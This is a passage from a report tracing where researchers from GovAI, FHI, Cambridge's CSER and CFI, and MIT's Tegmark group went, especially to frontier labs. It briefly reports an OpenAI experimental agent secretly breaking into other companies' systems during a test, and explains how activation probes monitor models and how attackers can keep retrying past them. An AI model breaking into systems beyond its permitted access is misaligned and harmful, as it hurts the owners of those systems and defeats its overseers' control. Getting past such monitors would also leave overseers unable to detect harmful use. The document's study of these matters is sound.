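GovAI has not been a university unit since 2021, so someone who joins a lab from GovAI counts as moving from an academic AI risk centre only if they held an earlier post at one. Its alumni still matter to the handover account, because GovAI is the clearest case of FHI starting something that outlived it. Its main training fellowship lasts three months, during which fellows choose a research project, work on it under a supervisor and attend seminars. The programme has grown very fast.

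| Year | Applications | Fellows | GovAI's spending | Frontier labs named in that year's report as destinations for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | $3.9 million | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | $6.07 million | Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | $11.9 million | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

The figure of 81 comes from the training section of GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), though the director's introduction gives 74. The larger number fits the report's statement that the programme grew by 125% in a year.

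About 60% of GovAI alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety. The 60% figure is the best available for what people do after GovAI, but it doesn't show how many went to labs, because it counts jobs at OpenAI, the Department of Commerce and think tanks together. The lists of employers include government bodies such as the EU AI Office, think tanks such as RAND, and one or two labs, but don't give the number of people who went to each. GovAI now has a database of its alumni's careers, so it could presumably work out the share who went to labs.

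GovAI also offers one-year research scholar posts, and the scholars' destinations are equally mixed. Of the first group, one came to lead a team at the think tank Demos, one headed a major project at RAND, and one founded an organisation that arranges talks between American and Chinese AI researchers. Scholars who left in 2024 went to the EU AI Office, Demos and Google DeepMind. Those who left in 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft.

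Lennart Heim of RAND joined the programme as a winter fellow with little experience, then became a research scholar and later a staff researcher. Within two years of his arrival, governments were regularly asking his advice on computing power and AI. He never joined a frontier lab. GovAI, which calls him an advertisement for its training, chose to write about a success, so his case may not be typical.

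It is uncertain how much GovAI contributed to its alumni's success. It had about 28 applicants for each place in 2023 and roughly 270 in 2024. People chosen from so many applicants would probably have found good jobs anyway, and many applicants were already established in neighbouring fields. In GovAI's first full survey of its alumni, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and would raise their impact by 50%. It's hard for people to judge how their careers would have gone without a programme they enjoyed, and those it helped most may have been more likely to respond.

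GovAI's staff list included 26 affiliates in November 2026, many of whom had never worked there. Four worked for Google DeepMind, and none for OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the rest were at universities, think tanks and other non-profits.

### People who went elsewhere

None of FHI's five best-known senior researchers (Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Drexler and Armstrong) left for a frontier lab. Armstrong, who is chief mathematician at an AI start-up, came closest.

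Toby Ord stayed at Oxford as a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance. He has also served on GovAI's board. The retention account needs qualifying in his case, because the university kept him after closing his institute. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is a senior research fellow at RAND Europe. In 2019, while at FHI, he argued that AI might develop as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and continued writing a very long book on what advanced civilisations could achieve.

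These people's reputations and research did not depend on access to the newest models. Several were also philosophers or general theorists, whom labs had less reason to recruit than people who could run experiments. Age and discipline may explain their choices better than any view of the companies.

Lewis Hammond, one of a younger group, joined FHI in 2019 and was still there in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. He has not joined any of the companies. In late 2026 he was a doctoral candidate at Oxford and research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work with one another and with people. GovAI says that its research on "cooperative AI" led to the foundation's creation with $15 million of philanthropic money. Dafoe, a Google DeepMind employee who helped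 to start the field, is a founder and trustee of the foundation.

People from FHI also went to universities, think tanks and new organisations. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a widely read 2018 report for FHI on China's AI capabilities, teaches political science at George Washington University. Katja Grace ran the survey in which AI researchers predicted when machines would match people and, with Evans and others, started the project that became AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts. Jason Matheny, whom Sandberg counts as an FHI alumnus, became head of RAND in 2022, and Drexler and Heim later went to work there.

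### Fourteen people in two photographs

Nearly everyone named in the preceding pages is there because their later career made them easy to notice. A researcher who joined OpenAI and then resigned publicly is much easier to find than an administrator who left for an ordinary job, so a list like this will exaggerate how common moves to labs were.

Two photographs in Sandberg's history offer a crude way around the problem, because they were taken before most of the careers of the people in them had taken shape. One shows nine people from the governance group around its launch in 2017, and the other shows six people discussing AI safety on 20 January 2018. Garfinkel is in both, so there are 14 different people.

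| Person | Photograph | Later career | Known job at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2017 | Directed FHI until it closed | No |
| Allan Dafoe | 2017 | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Carrick Flynn | 2017 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank; ran for Congress in 2022 | No |
| Ben Garfinkel | Both | Executive director of GovAI | No |
| Roxanne Heston | 2017 | Not traced | Unknown |
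| Jade Leung | 2017 | OpenAI, then the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Laura Pomarius | 2017 | Not traced | Unknown |
| Tanya Singh | 2017 | Ran FHI's operations; left in June 2022, next job not traced | Unknown |
| Baobao Zhang | 2017 | Associate professor at Syracuse University | No |
| Shahar Avin | 2018 | CSER, Cambridge | No |
| Jan Leike | 2018 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes |
| Jelena Luketina | 2018 | Not traced | Unknown |
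| Vladimir Mikulik | 2018 | DeepMind, apparently followed by Anthropic | Yes |
| Joar Skalse | 2018 | Not traced | Unknown |

At least four of the 14 worked at a frontier lab at some point. Dafoe, Leung and Leike held lab jobs that are on public record. Mikulik is counted because of his papers. He was first author of a DeepMind paper in 2020 and was later named on research from Anthropic. Garfinkel gave a talk at DeepMind in 2020, which does not count as working there. If all five people whose careers remain untraced also went to labs, the total would be nine, so the share is between 29% and 64%.

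Dafoe and Leike went straight from FHI to a lab, and Leung seems to have done so too. It is not clear that Mikulik ever held a post at FHI, so he may not count as someone who left it. Far fewer of the 14 are known to be at a lab now. Dafoe was at Google DeepMind in November 2026, and Leike was at Anthropic when Ough described his career. Mikulik may also be at a lab, but Leung has left.

The photographs also include two people who did not belong to FHI at the time. Leike was already working for DeepMind when he sat in on the discussion in January 2018. In the caption to a later picture, Sandberg identifies Avin as a member of CSER. Excluding them leaves 12 people, three of whom are known to have worked at a lab, though Mikulik's inclusion in the three is doubtful.

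Fourteen people are too few to estimate the rate for FHI. Even in a random sample of everyone who ever worked there, four movers out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 58%. This sample was not random, because Sandberg chose the pictures in 2024, when he knew what the people in them had become, and both date from the months when FHI was expanding its work on AI. The biologists, the philosophers of population ethics and the researchers who arrived after 2018 are missing. Including them would probably lower the rate, since labs had less use for their subjects, although recruitment by the labs also grew quickly after 2018.

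Neither picture includes Brundage, Sastry, Saunders or Farquhar, who all moved to labs. The pictures do show that FHI's AI meetings drew a mixed group, including a future head of a non-profit, a future professor, a candidate for Congress, a visitor from Cambridge and a man who already worked for DeepMind. Calculating an accurate rate of moves to labs would require the names of everyone FHI employed, including its administrators, and the next job each took.

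## Where people from the Cambridge centres went

The two Cambridge centres are a useful comparison with FHI because neither closed. At least three of their current or former researchers have worked at a frontier lab, and a fourth has reportedly joined one. All three confirmed cases are from CFI, the centre that works only on AI.

### From CFI to the labs

Matthew Crosby, who now uses the name Matthew McGill, held a research fellowship on CFI's "Kinds of Intelligence" project, which compares the minds of humans, animals and machines. He worked in Murray Shanahan's laboratory at Imperial College London, one of CFI's partners. IEEE Spectrum interviewed him as an organiser of the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which entrants built programs that had to find food in tasks borrowed from animal experiments. A typical experiment tests whether an animal will walk round a transparent barrier to reach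 food. According to *Challenge Accepted* (2019), the organisers did not tell entrants the exact tasks in advance. This made the comparison with animals fairer, because entrants could not train a program for each task.

McGill is now a senior research scientist at DeepMind, where he builds intelligent agents, according to his page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). This is general AI research, so his case fits the supply account better than the handover account. CFI studies the consequences of AI, and it paid for a few years of his work before he went on to help a company build it. But CFI hired him because he already knew how to build AI systems, and DeepMind might have hired him anyway. Shanahan has also worked at DeepMind since 2017 and is still a professor at Imperial. Whether he counts as a mover depends on whether leading CFI's work at a partner university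 was a post at the centre.

Henry Shevlin joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 with the job title "Philosopher", according to *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* in the student newspaper Varsity. He works there on machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI, and preparing for AI as capable as humans. He had come to CFI in May 2017 from Baruch College in New York, with a doctorate on consciousness and short-term memory, and became its associate director for education. He co-founded master's programmes in AI ethics that he describes as the UK's first, and oversaw more than 100 graduate students.

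Shevlin studies, among other subjects, how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious. Scientists base their theories of consciousness mostly on experiments with people. Suppose a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to the systems for memory, speech and planning. To apply this theory to a chatbot, someone must decide how closely the chatbot's broadcasting has to resemble a brain's. A strict standard would exclude every machine and perhaps some animals, while a loose one might include simple programs. He discussed this "specificity problem" in a 2021 paper. The answer matters to AI companies because it could affect what they owe to their own products.

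Shevlin's CV, *Henry Shevlin* (2026), shows that he still holds his Cambridge post. Oxford refused Dafoe the same arrangement in 2021, and FHI lost its governance team as a result. Cambridge may have found Shevlin's case easier because he did not run a centre. The university keeps an experienced teacher this way, but papers he writes while DeepMind employs him fail the basic test of independence.

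Charlotte Stix held a research post at CFI and coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI before joining OpenAI. She later left to lead governance work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

### CSER's researchers

The fourth person to move, Haydn Belfield, has reportedly gone to Google DeepMind. He joined CSER in January 2017 after working for a Labour MP. The University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* describes his doctoral research there on what the history of arms control can teach governments about AI. Neither that page nor his CSER profile mentions Google DeepMind. CSER still listed him as staff in January 2025, so he probably left after that. A paper he posted in July 2025 gives his affiliation as CFI, but he had dated it September 2024.

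In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes that governments control advanced AI through the chips needed to train it. Developers planning to use more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model would have to notify their government, and later might need its approval. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough chips, and a country without such rules could not import them. Eventually the United States and its allies could train the largest models in a joint project. Belfield concedes that the case for these measures weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with much less computing power.

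If Belfield has joined Google DeepMind, the company has hired someone who argued publicly that governments should be able to block its largest projects. That suggests it wanted more than reassuring publicity, though it could still ignore his advice.

Shahar Avin went to government instead. In May 2024 CSER announced that he would lead a grant programme at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The grants funded research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. He moved temporarily, on secondment, and kept his Cambridge job. In 2026 he was an assistant research professor at CSER.

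Jess Whittlestone left CSER to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. She and Belfield had already written a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks with the think tank's co-founder, Angus Mercer, and others. Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at CSER, went to the Institute for Law & AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed in Cambridge. He was CSER's interim director until July 2023, then concentrated on AI governance and safety, and by 2026 was an associate director of CFI. CSER counted him among its alumni in January 2025, although he had never left the university.

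### How many people moved

CSER listed 18 full-time staff and 29 alumni that month. None of these 47 people has a confirmed job at a frontier lab, and only Belfield is reported to have taken one. There could be others, because CSER does not say where its alumni went. Twenty of the 29 alumni were still research affiliates, but Dafoe was also an affiliate while he worked at Google DeepMind, so the title does not show who employs them.

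At least four of the 14 people in the FHI photographs went to labs. At that rate, about 13 of CSER's 47 would have gone too, and that many moves would be hard to miss. But the comparison is unfair to FHI because the photographs show people who worked on AI, while CSER's lists cover all its subjects and its administrators. Perhaps ten of the 47 worked mainly on AI, and Belfield alone would be a tenth of that group.

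Moves from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are harder to count. Its jobs page mentions former staff who won posts at Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford, but no companies. The page is meant to attract academics, so it would naturally feature academic careers.

Shevlin, McGill, Karina Vold and Marta Halina of CFI wrote a 2019 paper on the limits of machine intelligence. Shevlin and McGill went to DeepMind, Vold became a professor at Toronto, and Halina stayed at Cambridge. Four people are too few to establish how often CFI researchers moved to labs, and these four did research on intelligence that was close to DeepMind's own interests.

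| Person | Cambridge centre | Later work | Frontier lab job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew McGill (Crosby) | CFI, at Imperial | DeepMind | Yes |
| Henry Shevlin | CFI | Google DeepMind, with his CFI post | Yes |
| Charlotte Stix | CFI | European Commission, OpenAI, Apollo Research | Yes |
| Haydn Belfield | CSER | Reportedly Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed |
| Shahar Avin | CSER | AI Safety Institute on secondment, then CSER | No |
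| Jess Whittlestone | CSER | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | No |
| Matthijs Maas | CSER | Institute for Law & AI | No |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | CSER | CFI | No |
| Karina Vold | CFI | University of Toronto | No |
| Marta Halina | CFI | University of Cambridge | No |

Of the people named here, three have worked at labs, or four counting Belfield, and four have worked in government or at policy and research organisations outside the universities. The second group includes Stix, who has also worked at a lab, and Avin, who later returned to Cambridge. These names do not show the lean towards government and think tanks that one might expect given how many philosophers and policy researchers Cambridge had. Academic posts were probably the most common destination, since most of CSER's alumni worked on subjects other than AI.

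### Investors, affiliates and company money

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, has invested in two of the three frontier labs. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He was also on CSER's advisory board in January 2025, so he was advising a centre that studies the dangers of AI while he stood to gain if Anthropic did well.

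Tallinn has also funded CSER. He supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away, and CSER had received more than $200,000 from the fund by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. That would pay about two researchers for a year, so CSER did not depend on it. Advisory boards do not normally decide what researchers publish. An investor who worries about AI can also press a company to be careful, although he loses money if caution lets a competitor get ahead. Tallinn's position is a conflict of interest that readers of CSER's work on AI companies should know about, but it isn't evidence of why anyone left Cambridge.

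Some lab employees have kept honorary ties to the centres. Dafoe did so at CSER, and CFI lists McGill as an associate fellow. Such titles are usually unpaid, and they make it easier for company researchers to keep working with academics.

In 2022 Google gave Shevlin $50,000 for work on language models and empathy, four years before he joined its AI lab. One gift doesn't prove that Google was recruiting him, but any research the gift paid for fails the money test, even though he was then a full-time academic at Cambridge.

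Joint papers were more common than either. Avin and Belfield shared lead authorship of a 2020 report with Miles Brundage of OpenAI and others on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who both later went to Anthropic, also contributed. The report recommended that governments fund more computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims about their systems.

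### David Krueger's group

Cambridge also had an alignment group that belonged to neither centre. It was led by David Krueger, who became an assistant professor in the engineering department in 2021 and was a research affiliate of CSER. His students did technical work similar to what CHAI's students do at Berkeley.

In 2022 Krueger, his student Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on goal misgeneralisation. They trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. It had learned to play well but to pursue the wrong goal, and the researchers could not have detected this from its training score. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind was a co-author, but a university could have done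 the experiment alone because it needed only a freely available game and modest computing power.

Krueger, a professor of alignment at Cambridge, worked with the British government's AI taskforce in 2023, before it became the AI Safety Institute, and moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. His departure supports the part of the retention account about universities losing people, but it does not explain moves to companies.

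CSER's lists do not include his students, so the lists cannot show how many of them joined labs. These students probably had the skills that labs wanted most, and leaving them out makes Cambridge's contribution look smaller than it was. But they count as movers from an AI risk centre only if they also held a post at CSER or CFI.

### The ERA fellowship

ERA, a training fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 people. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists employers for 27 of them and mentions neither CSER nor CFI, so an ERA fellowship does not count as a post at either centre.

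| Kind of employer | ERA alumni listed |
|---|---|
| UK and US government AI institutes | 4 |
| Policy and governance organisations, such as GovAI and RAND | 12 |
| Technical safety organisations, such as Apollo Research | 5 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 2 |
| Others, including a funder, a magazine and a start-up | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic | 0 |

The zero is weak evidence about ERA's fellows as a whole, because ERA chose these people as examples of alumni working to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and they make up at most 14% of its fellows. ERA may have left out alumni at labs, either by chance or because it preferred other examples. The list is also partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, but a longer profile on the same page lists her as working on AI governance at Microsoft.

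Even so, the list shows that many jobs in AI safety now exist outside both labs and universities. Some fellows try to influence companies without joining them. A 2025 fellow credited ERA with helping the study *Deep Ignorance* reach people at frontier companies. The study tested whether removing dangerous biological information from a model's training data makes the model harder to misuse.

### CFI and CSER in 2026

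The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* directory now lists 27 people: 20 from CFI, five from the centre for human-inspired AI, and two from CSER, who are Avin and the centre's director, Sonja Amadae. Of the ten people who held research posts at CSER in January 2025, only Avin is listed.

The directory may be incomplete, since it also omits Shevlin. But three of the missing CSER researchers, Constantin Arnscheidt, SJ Beard and Maurice Chiodo, are also absent from the institute's wider list of 53 people. If CSER has shrunk this much, expired contracts are a more likely cause than recruitment by labs, since several of the ten did not work on AI.

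CSER's direction has also moved away from AI. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became its director in July 2023. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge announced an open course on nuclear weapons that it had helped launch.

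CFI has continued to hire. Christoph Winter, who founded the Institute for Law & AI, and Lucius Caviola, a social scientist formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, are now university assistant professors there. Posts like these are usually more secure than FHI's short contracts, and CFI's master's courses give the university a continuing reason to pay for them. The Leverhulme Trust's original ten-year grant was due to run out around the end of 2026, so CFI's researchers without teaching posts may soon have to find other funding or employers.

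## Where people from the MIT groups went

Only one student from Max Tegmark's group at MIT, Joshua Engels, clearly went to a frontier lab. Wes Gurnee worked with the group and then joined Anthropic, but he had a different supervisor. The group is so small that including or excluding one person can substantially change any count of its moves.

### Tegmark's students

Seven students either are listed on the page of the Tegmark AI Safety Group, which dates from about 2024, or wrote recent theses that Tegmark supervised. Three of them have later jobs on public record.

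Ziming Liu was one of the most productive students in Tegmark's group. He took his doctorate in physics in 2025 and is now an assistant professor in Beijing, according to Tsinghua University's *Ziming Liu*. Part of his thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, deals with "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Liu found that this delay occurs only under certain training settings, so a developer can avoid it by choosing others. In an interview, AIVO's *AI + Science*, he said that he had applied to six physics programmes and that only MIT accepted him, because it hosted IAIFI, an institute for AI and fundamental physics.

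Eric Michaud also finished his doctorate in physics in 2025. His best-known paper tries to explain why AI models improve so steadily as they grow. It treats a model's ability as a long list of separate small skills, some needed far more often than others, and assumes that a growing network learns the most common ones first. If the skill in place *k* on the list comes up in proportion to 1/*k*², a network that has learned the first *n* skills will make errors roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so one with 200 skills makes about half as many errors as one with 100. Michaud developed the theory at a university, but a company could use one like it to plan larger models.

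Michaud's CV shows that he spent the summer of 2025 at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models. By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute, a non-profit in California, and had co-written *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) with 13 others, none of whom worked at a frontier lab. The paper argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is within reach, partly because researchers can record every weight and every step of training. They can do this only for networks that they train themselves or that someone else has released. They can pursue the theory without the labs' help as long as small networks behave enough like the largest ones.

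Engels is a research scientist on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile on the website of the training fellowship MATS. He had been a doctoral student, but the thesis he submitted in May 2025 was for a master's degree, so he seems to have left before finishing his doctorate. He counts as a mover whether or not he finished it.

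Subhash Kantamneni completed his master's degree in the same month. A profile for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), reported that Berkeley had just accepted him to a doctoral programme, but it is unclear whether he went there or took a job.

| Person | Link with Tegmark's group | Left MIT | Later work | Known job at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailin Wu | Co-author, supervisor unclear | 2019 | Stanford, then Westlake University | No |
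| Vedang Lad | Master's student | 2024 | Not traced | Unknown |
| Isaac Liao | Master's student | 2024 | Not traced | Unknown |
| Joshua Engels | Doctoral student | 2025 | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student | 2025 | Accepted by Berkeley, then not traced | Unknown |
| Eric Michaud | Doctoral student | 2025 | Goodfire, then Astera Institute | No |
| Ziming Liu | Doctoral student | 2025 | Tsinghua University | No |
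| David Baek | Doctoral student | Unclear | Not traced | Unknown |
| Wes Gurnee | Co-author, different supervisor | 2025 | Anthropic | Yes |

Leaving out the two co-authors, one of the seven students went to a lab, one to a university and one to a non-profit. Depending on where the other four went, the share who joined labs could be anywhere from 14% to 71%, which is too wide a range to compare with FHI's or CSER's share.

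These figures can't show whether the share rose after 2022 either, because Wu is the only person in the table who left earlier. In 2019 he published a paper with Tegmark on an "AI physicist", a program that looks for simple physical laws in data. Westlake University's *Tailin Wu, Ph.D* records that he then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford before taking a faculty post in China. Of the four people in the table who left in 2025 and whose later work is clear, two went to labs, counting Gurnee. A rise is still plausible, since Anthropic did not exist in 2019.

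Postdoctoral researchers are harder to trace than students, because they don't write a thesis that names a supervisor. Peter Park, for example, held an MIT fellowship in AI existential safety in 2024, when Live Science's *'Master of deception'* covered his review of research on deceptive AI systems. His group and his next job are unclear.

### Why labs hire for interpretability

Labs advertise for interpretability skills by name. Anthropic has sought a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* to help work out how trained models function, because it considers this understanding the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. In another notice, Anthropic said it had no management openings on the team but was still recruiting engineers and scientists.

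The skill can be used to monitor a model while it works. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a test that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is above a threshold. Researchers choose the weights by fitting them to examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the activations were 2, 0.5 and −1 and the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, the total would be 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero would flag the text. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but a probe still needs far less computation than the billions of calculations a large model performs to produce each word, so a company can run one on every conversation.

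At MIT, Engels did similar work with Michaud, Liao, Gurnee and Tegmark, studying how language models represent ideas such as the days of the week. Engels (2025) reports in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that models arrange the days in a circle. Many researchers had assumed that a model stores each idea as a direction, so that a single number measures how strongly the idea is present. A single number would place the days on a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. A model can find the day five days after Friday by moving five places round the circle to Wednesday. The researchers established that the models use the circle to get their answers.

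Kantamneni (2025), in *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, found something similar for numbers, which models place on a helix, a curve that circles round repeatedly as it rises. The models add two numbers by turning round the helix, much as the hand of a clock moves.

Both students also tested a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The hope is that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable idea. If so, probes should do better on this list, but they did not consistently do better. Kantamneni tested the tool where it seemed most likely to help, such as when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, and it beat simpler methods only occasionally. Engels also found that autoencoders of different sizes did badly on the same words, which suggests that a bigger one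 will not fix the problem.

These negative results are useful to a company that has to choose a monitoring method. Engels went on to write *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) with Conmy and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. Within about a year, he had gone from comparing probes for a thesis to helping design them for Gemini, Google's commercial AI model. His co-authors also included Rohin Shah, who had joined DeepMind from CHAI at Berkeley, and Bilal Chughtai. Chughtai was still listed at Apollo Research, a London non-profit, in January 2025, on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

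Some of the work inside labs could have been done outside them. Conmy's list also includes a 2026 paper, co-written by Engels, on where the values of Olmo come from. Olmo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, so academics could have done that study without a company's permission. They could not have designed probes for Gemini, because they cannot see its activations.

Gurnee's career shows the same change of access more clearly. His MIT thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, relied on open models. He compared models trained from different random starting settings and found that 1% to 5% of their neurons behaved alike in each. He also found neurons that track places and dates. At Anthropic, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he works on tracing the steps the company's own frontier models take to reach their answers.

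That profile also makes it hard to credit Tegmark's group with Gurnee's move. His supervisor was Dimitris Bertsimas, a specialist in operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions. Gurnee learned much of his interpretability at MATS in the winter of 2022–23 from Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind. That round had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, some from Anthropic, so lab researchers could get to know promising students long before they finished their degrees.

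Company researchers had also done much to create the field. Chris Olah and his colleagues worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Liu and Michaud began their doctorates. The handover account is therefore weaker for MIT than for FHI, which can claim to have worked on AI safety before the companies did. Tegmark's students joined a field where company researchers were already leaders. The supply account fits Engels better, although the company hired him to make a product safer, which the centres would also have wanted.

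### MIT groups that were not AI risk centres

Aleksander Madry, a professor of computer science, went from MIT to OpenAI in 2023. His group was not an AI risk centre. It studied robustness, meaning whether a system still works when someone tries to fool it. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and yet a program that recognised a panda now reports a gibbon. In 2017 Madry and his colleagues proposed training a network on the most damaging version of every picture. They wrote the aim as

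min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change too small to notice, *θ* the network's weights and *L* its error. The inner part finds the worst small change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make the network's error on it as small as possible.

Madry took leave from MIT to lead OpenAI's new Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes. Saachi Jain, who became OpenAI's safety chief, had been his doctoral student and had written papers with him on how image classifiers fail. Neither came from an AI risk centre, but both reached more senior safety jobs than anyone from Tegmark's group. OpenAI had millions of users and needed their expertise in making systems withstand attack, whatever they thought about existential risk.

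Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group has interests closer to those of Tegmark's group. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote with his student Stephen Casper and others, surveys ways to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, so the group was working on the skill that labs were starting to recruit for. Casper was still at MIT in January 2025. Another member, Yocum, took a master's degree there and in 2024 began a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell at CHAI, where Hadfield-Menell had trained. Michaud had gone the other way, from an internship at CHAI to Tegmark's group. The three accounts barely cover people who, like Yocum and Michaud, move from one alignment group to another.

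Two MIT groups with no special interest in AI risk kept better records. MIT CSAIL's *Former Members*, for a probabilistic computing group, lists the next job of each person who left. The first ten left between 2012 and 2017, for employers including Twitter, McKinsey and a trading firm. One of them, Tejas Kulkarni, went straight to DeepMind in 2016. Owain Evans left the same group for Oxford in 2015 and worked on AI safety at FHI, so the centres also recruited from ordinary university groups.

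IAIFI's *Alumni* lists eight former fellows of the physics institute that helped Liu get into MIT. Anna Golubeva is at Anthropic, and another fellow is at Meta, which counts as a frontier lab only under a looser definition. Five of the other six work at universities, three of them as assistant professors, and the sixth is a research scientist elsewhere. At least one more former fellow joined Anthropic in 2024 and has since also become an assistant professor at Boston University.

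The confirmed figure for Tegmark's students is one in seven, which is not obviously different from one in ten or one in eight. The numbers are very small and the lists cover different years, but they give no sign that studying AI risk made people at MIT more likely to join a lab. People with no connection to a centre have joined labs too. Zhengxuan Wu, a Stanford computer scientist (not the physicist Tailin Wu), finished his doctorate in 2026 and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as Engels has done. MAIA, an MIT student club for people interested in alignment, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its former members' employers, but it also accepts students from other universities.

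If ordinary machine-learning groups sent as many people to labs as the centres did, the supply account would no longer be a reason to criticise the centres in particular. A company that could hire from Madry's group, Stanford or a physics institute didn't depend on Tegmark to train its staff. The public would still lose independent experts, probably many more than a count of departures from the centres would show. But closing the centres, or persuading their students to stay away from companies, would do little to prevent that loss.

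The handover account would then depend on people from the centres doing different work once they reached the labs. That is difficult to argue because Engels and Zhengxuan Wu have done similar work at the same company. A centre might still change which team a student joins. After a few years with Tegmark, someone who would otherwise have worked on Gemini's speed might choose to work on its safety. Testing this would require comparing students from the two kinds of group who had similar skills and job offers, and counting how many chose safety teams.

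The comparison best supports the retention account, which does not assume the centres are special. A university can lose a robustness researcher for much the same reasons as an alignment researcher. The IAIFI fellows' careers also suggest that people stay when there are posts for them, though physicists who want to be professors may be easier to keep than programmers several companies are trying to hire.

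### Victoria Krakovna

One founder of Tegmark's non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, went to a frontier lab. Victoria Krakovna earned her doctorate in statistics at Harvard and joined DeepMind in 2016 to work on AI safety. She does not count as an MIT mover because she never held a post in Tegmark's MIT group, though it is easy to mistake her for one since they co-founded the institute in the Boston area. Her case is better evidence for the influence of the wider community around the centres, where a student could become interested in AI risk without enrolling at any of them.

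### Tegmark and the labs

Tegmark has become one of the best-known critics of the companies that employ Engels and Gurnee. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had secretly broken into several other companies' systems during what was meant to be a controlled test. Tegmark told Democracy Now that the agent was a "canary in the coal mine" and accused Silicon Valley's leaders of seeking to replace humans.

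Someone who holds these views can still be glad that a former student works on safety at Google DeepMind. But if align-washing is a real danger, a critic who trained some of a lab's safety staff may find it harder to warn about it.

There is also a technical disagreement. Tegmark's group aims to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, then to make it more trustworthy, and finally to guarantee that it is, with each aim harder than the last. A probe helps only with diagnosis. If a probe catches 99% of dangerous requests, 100 out of every 10,000 still get through, and an attacker can keep trying. To guarantee that a system is safe, Tegmark wants to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as a program whose behaviour mathematicians can prove.

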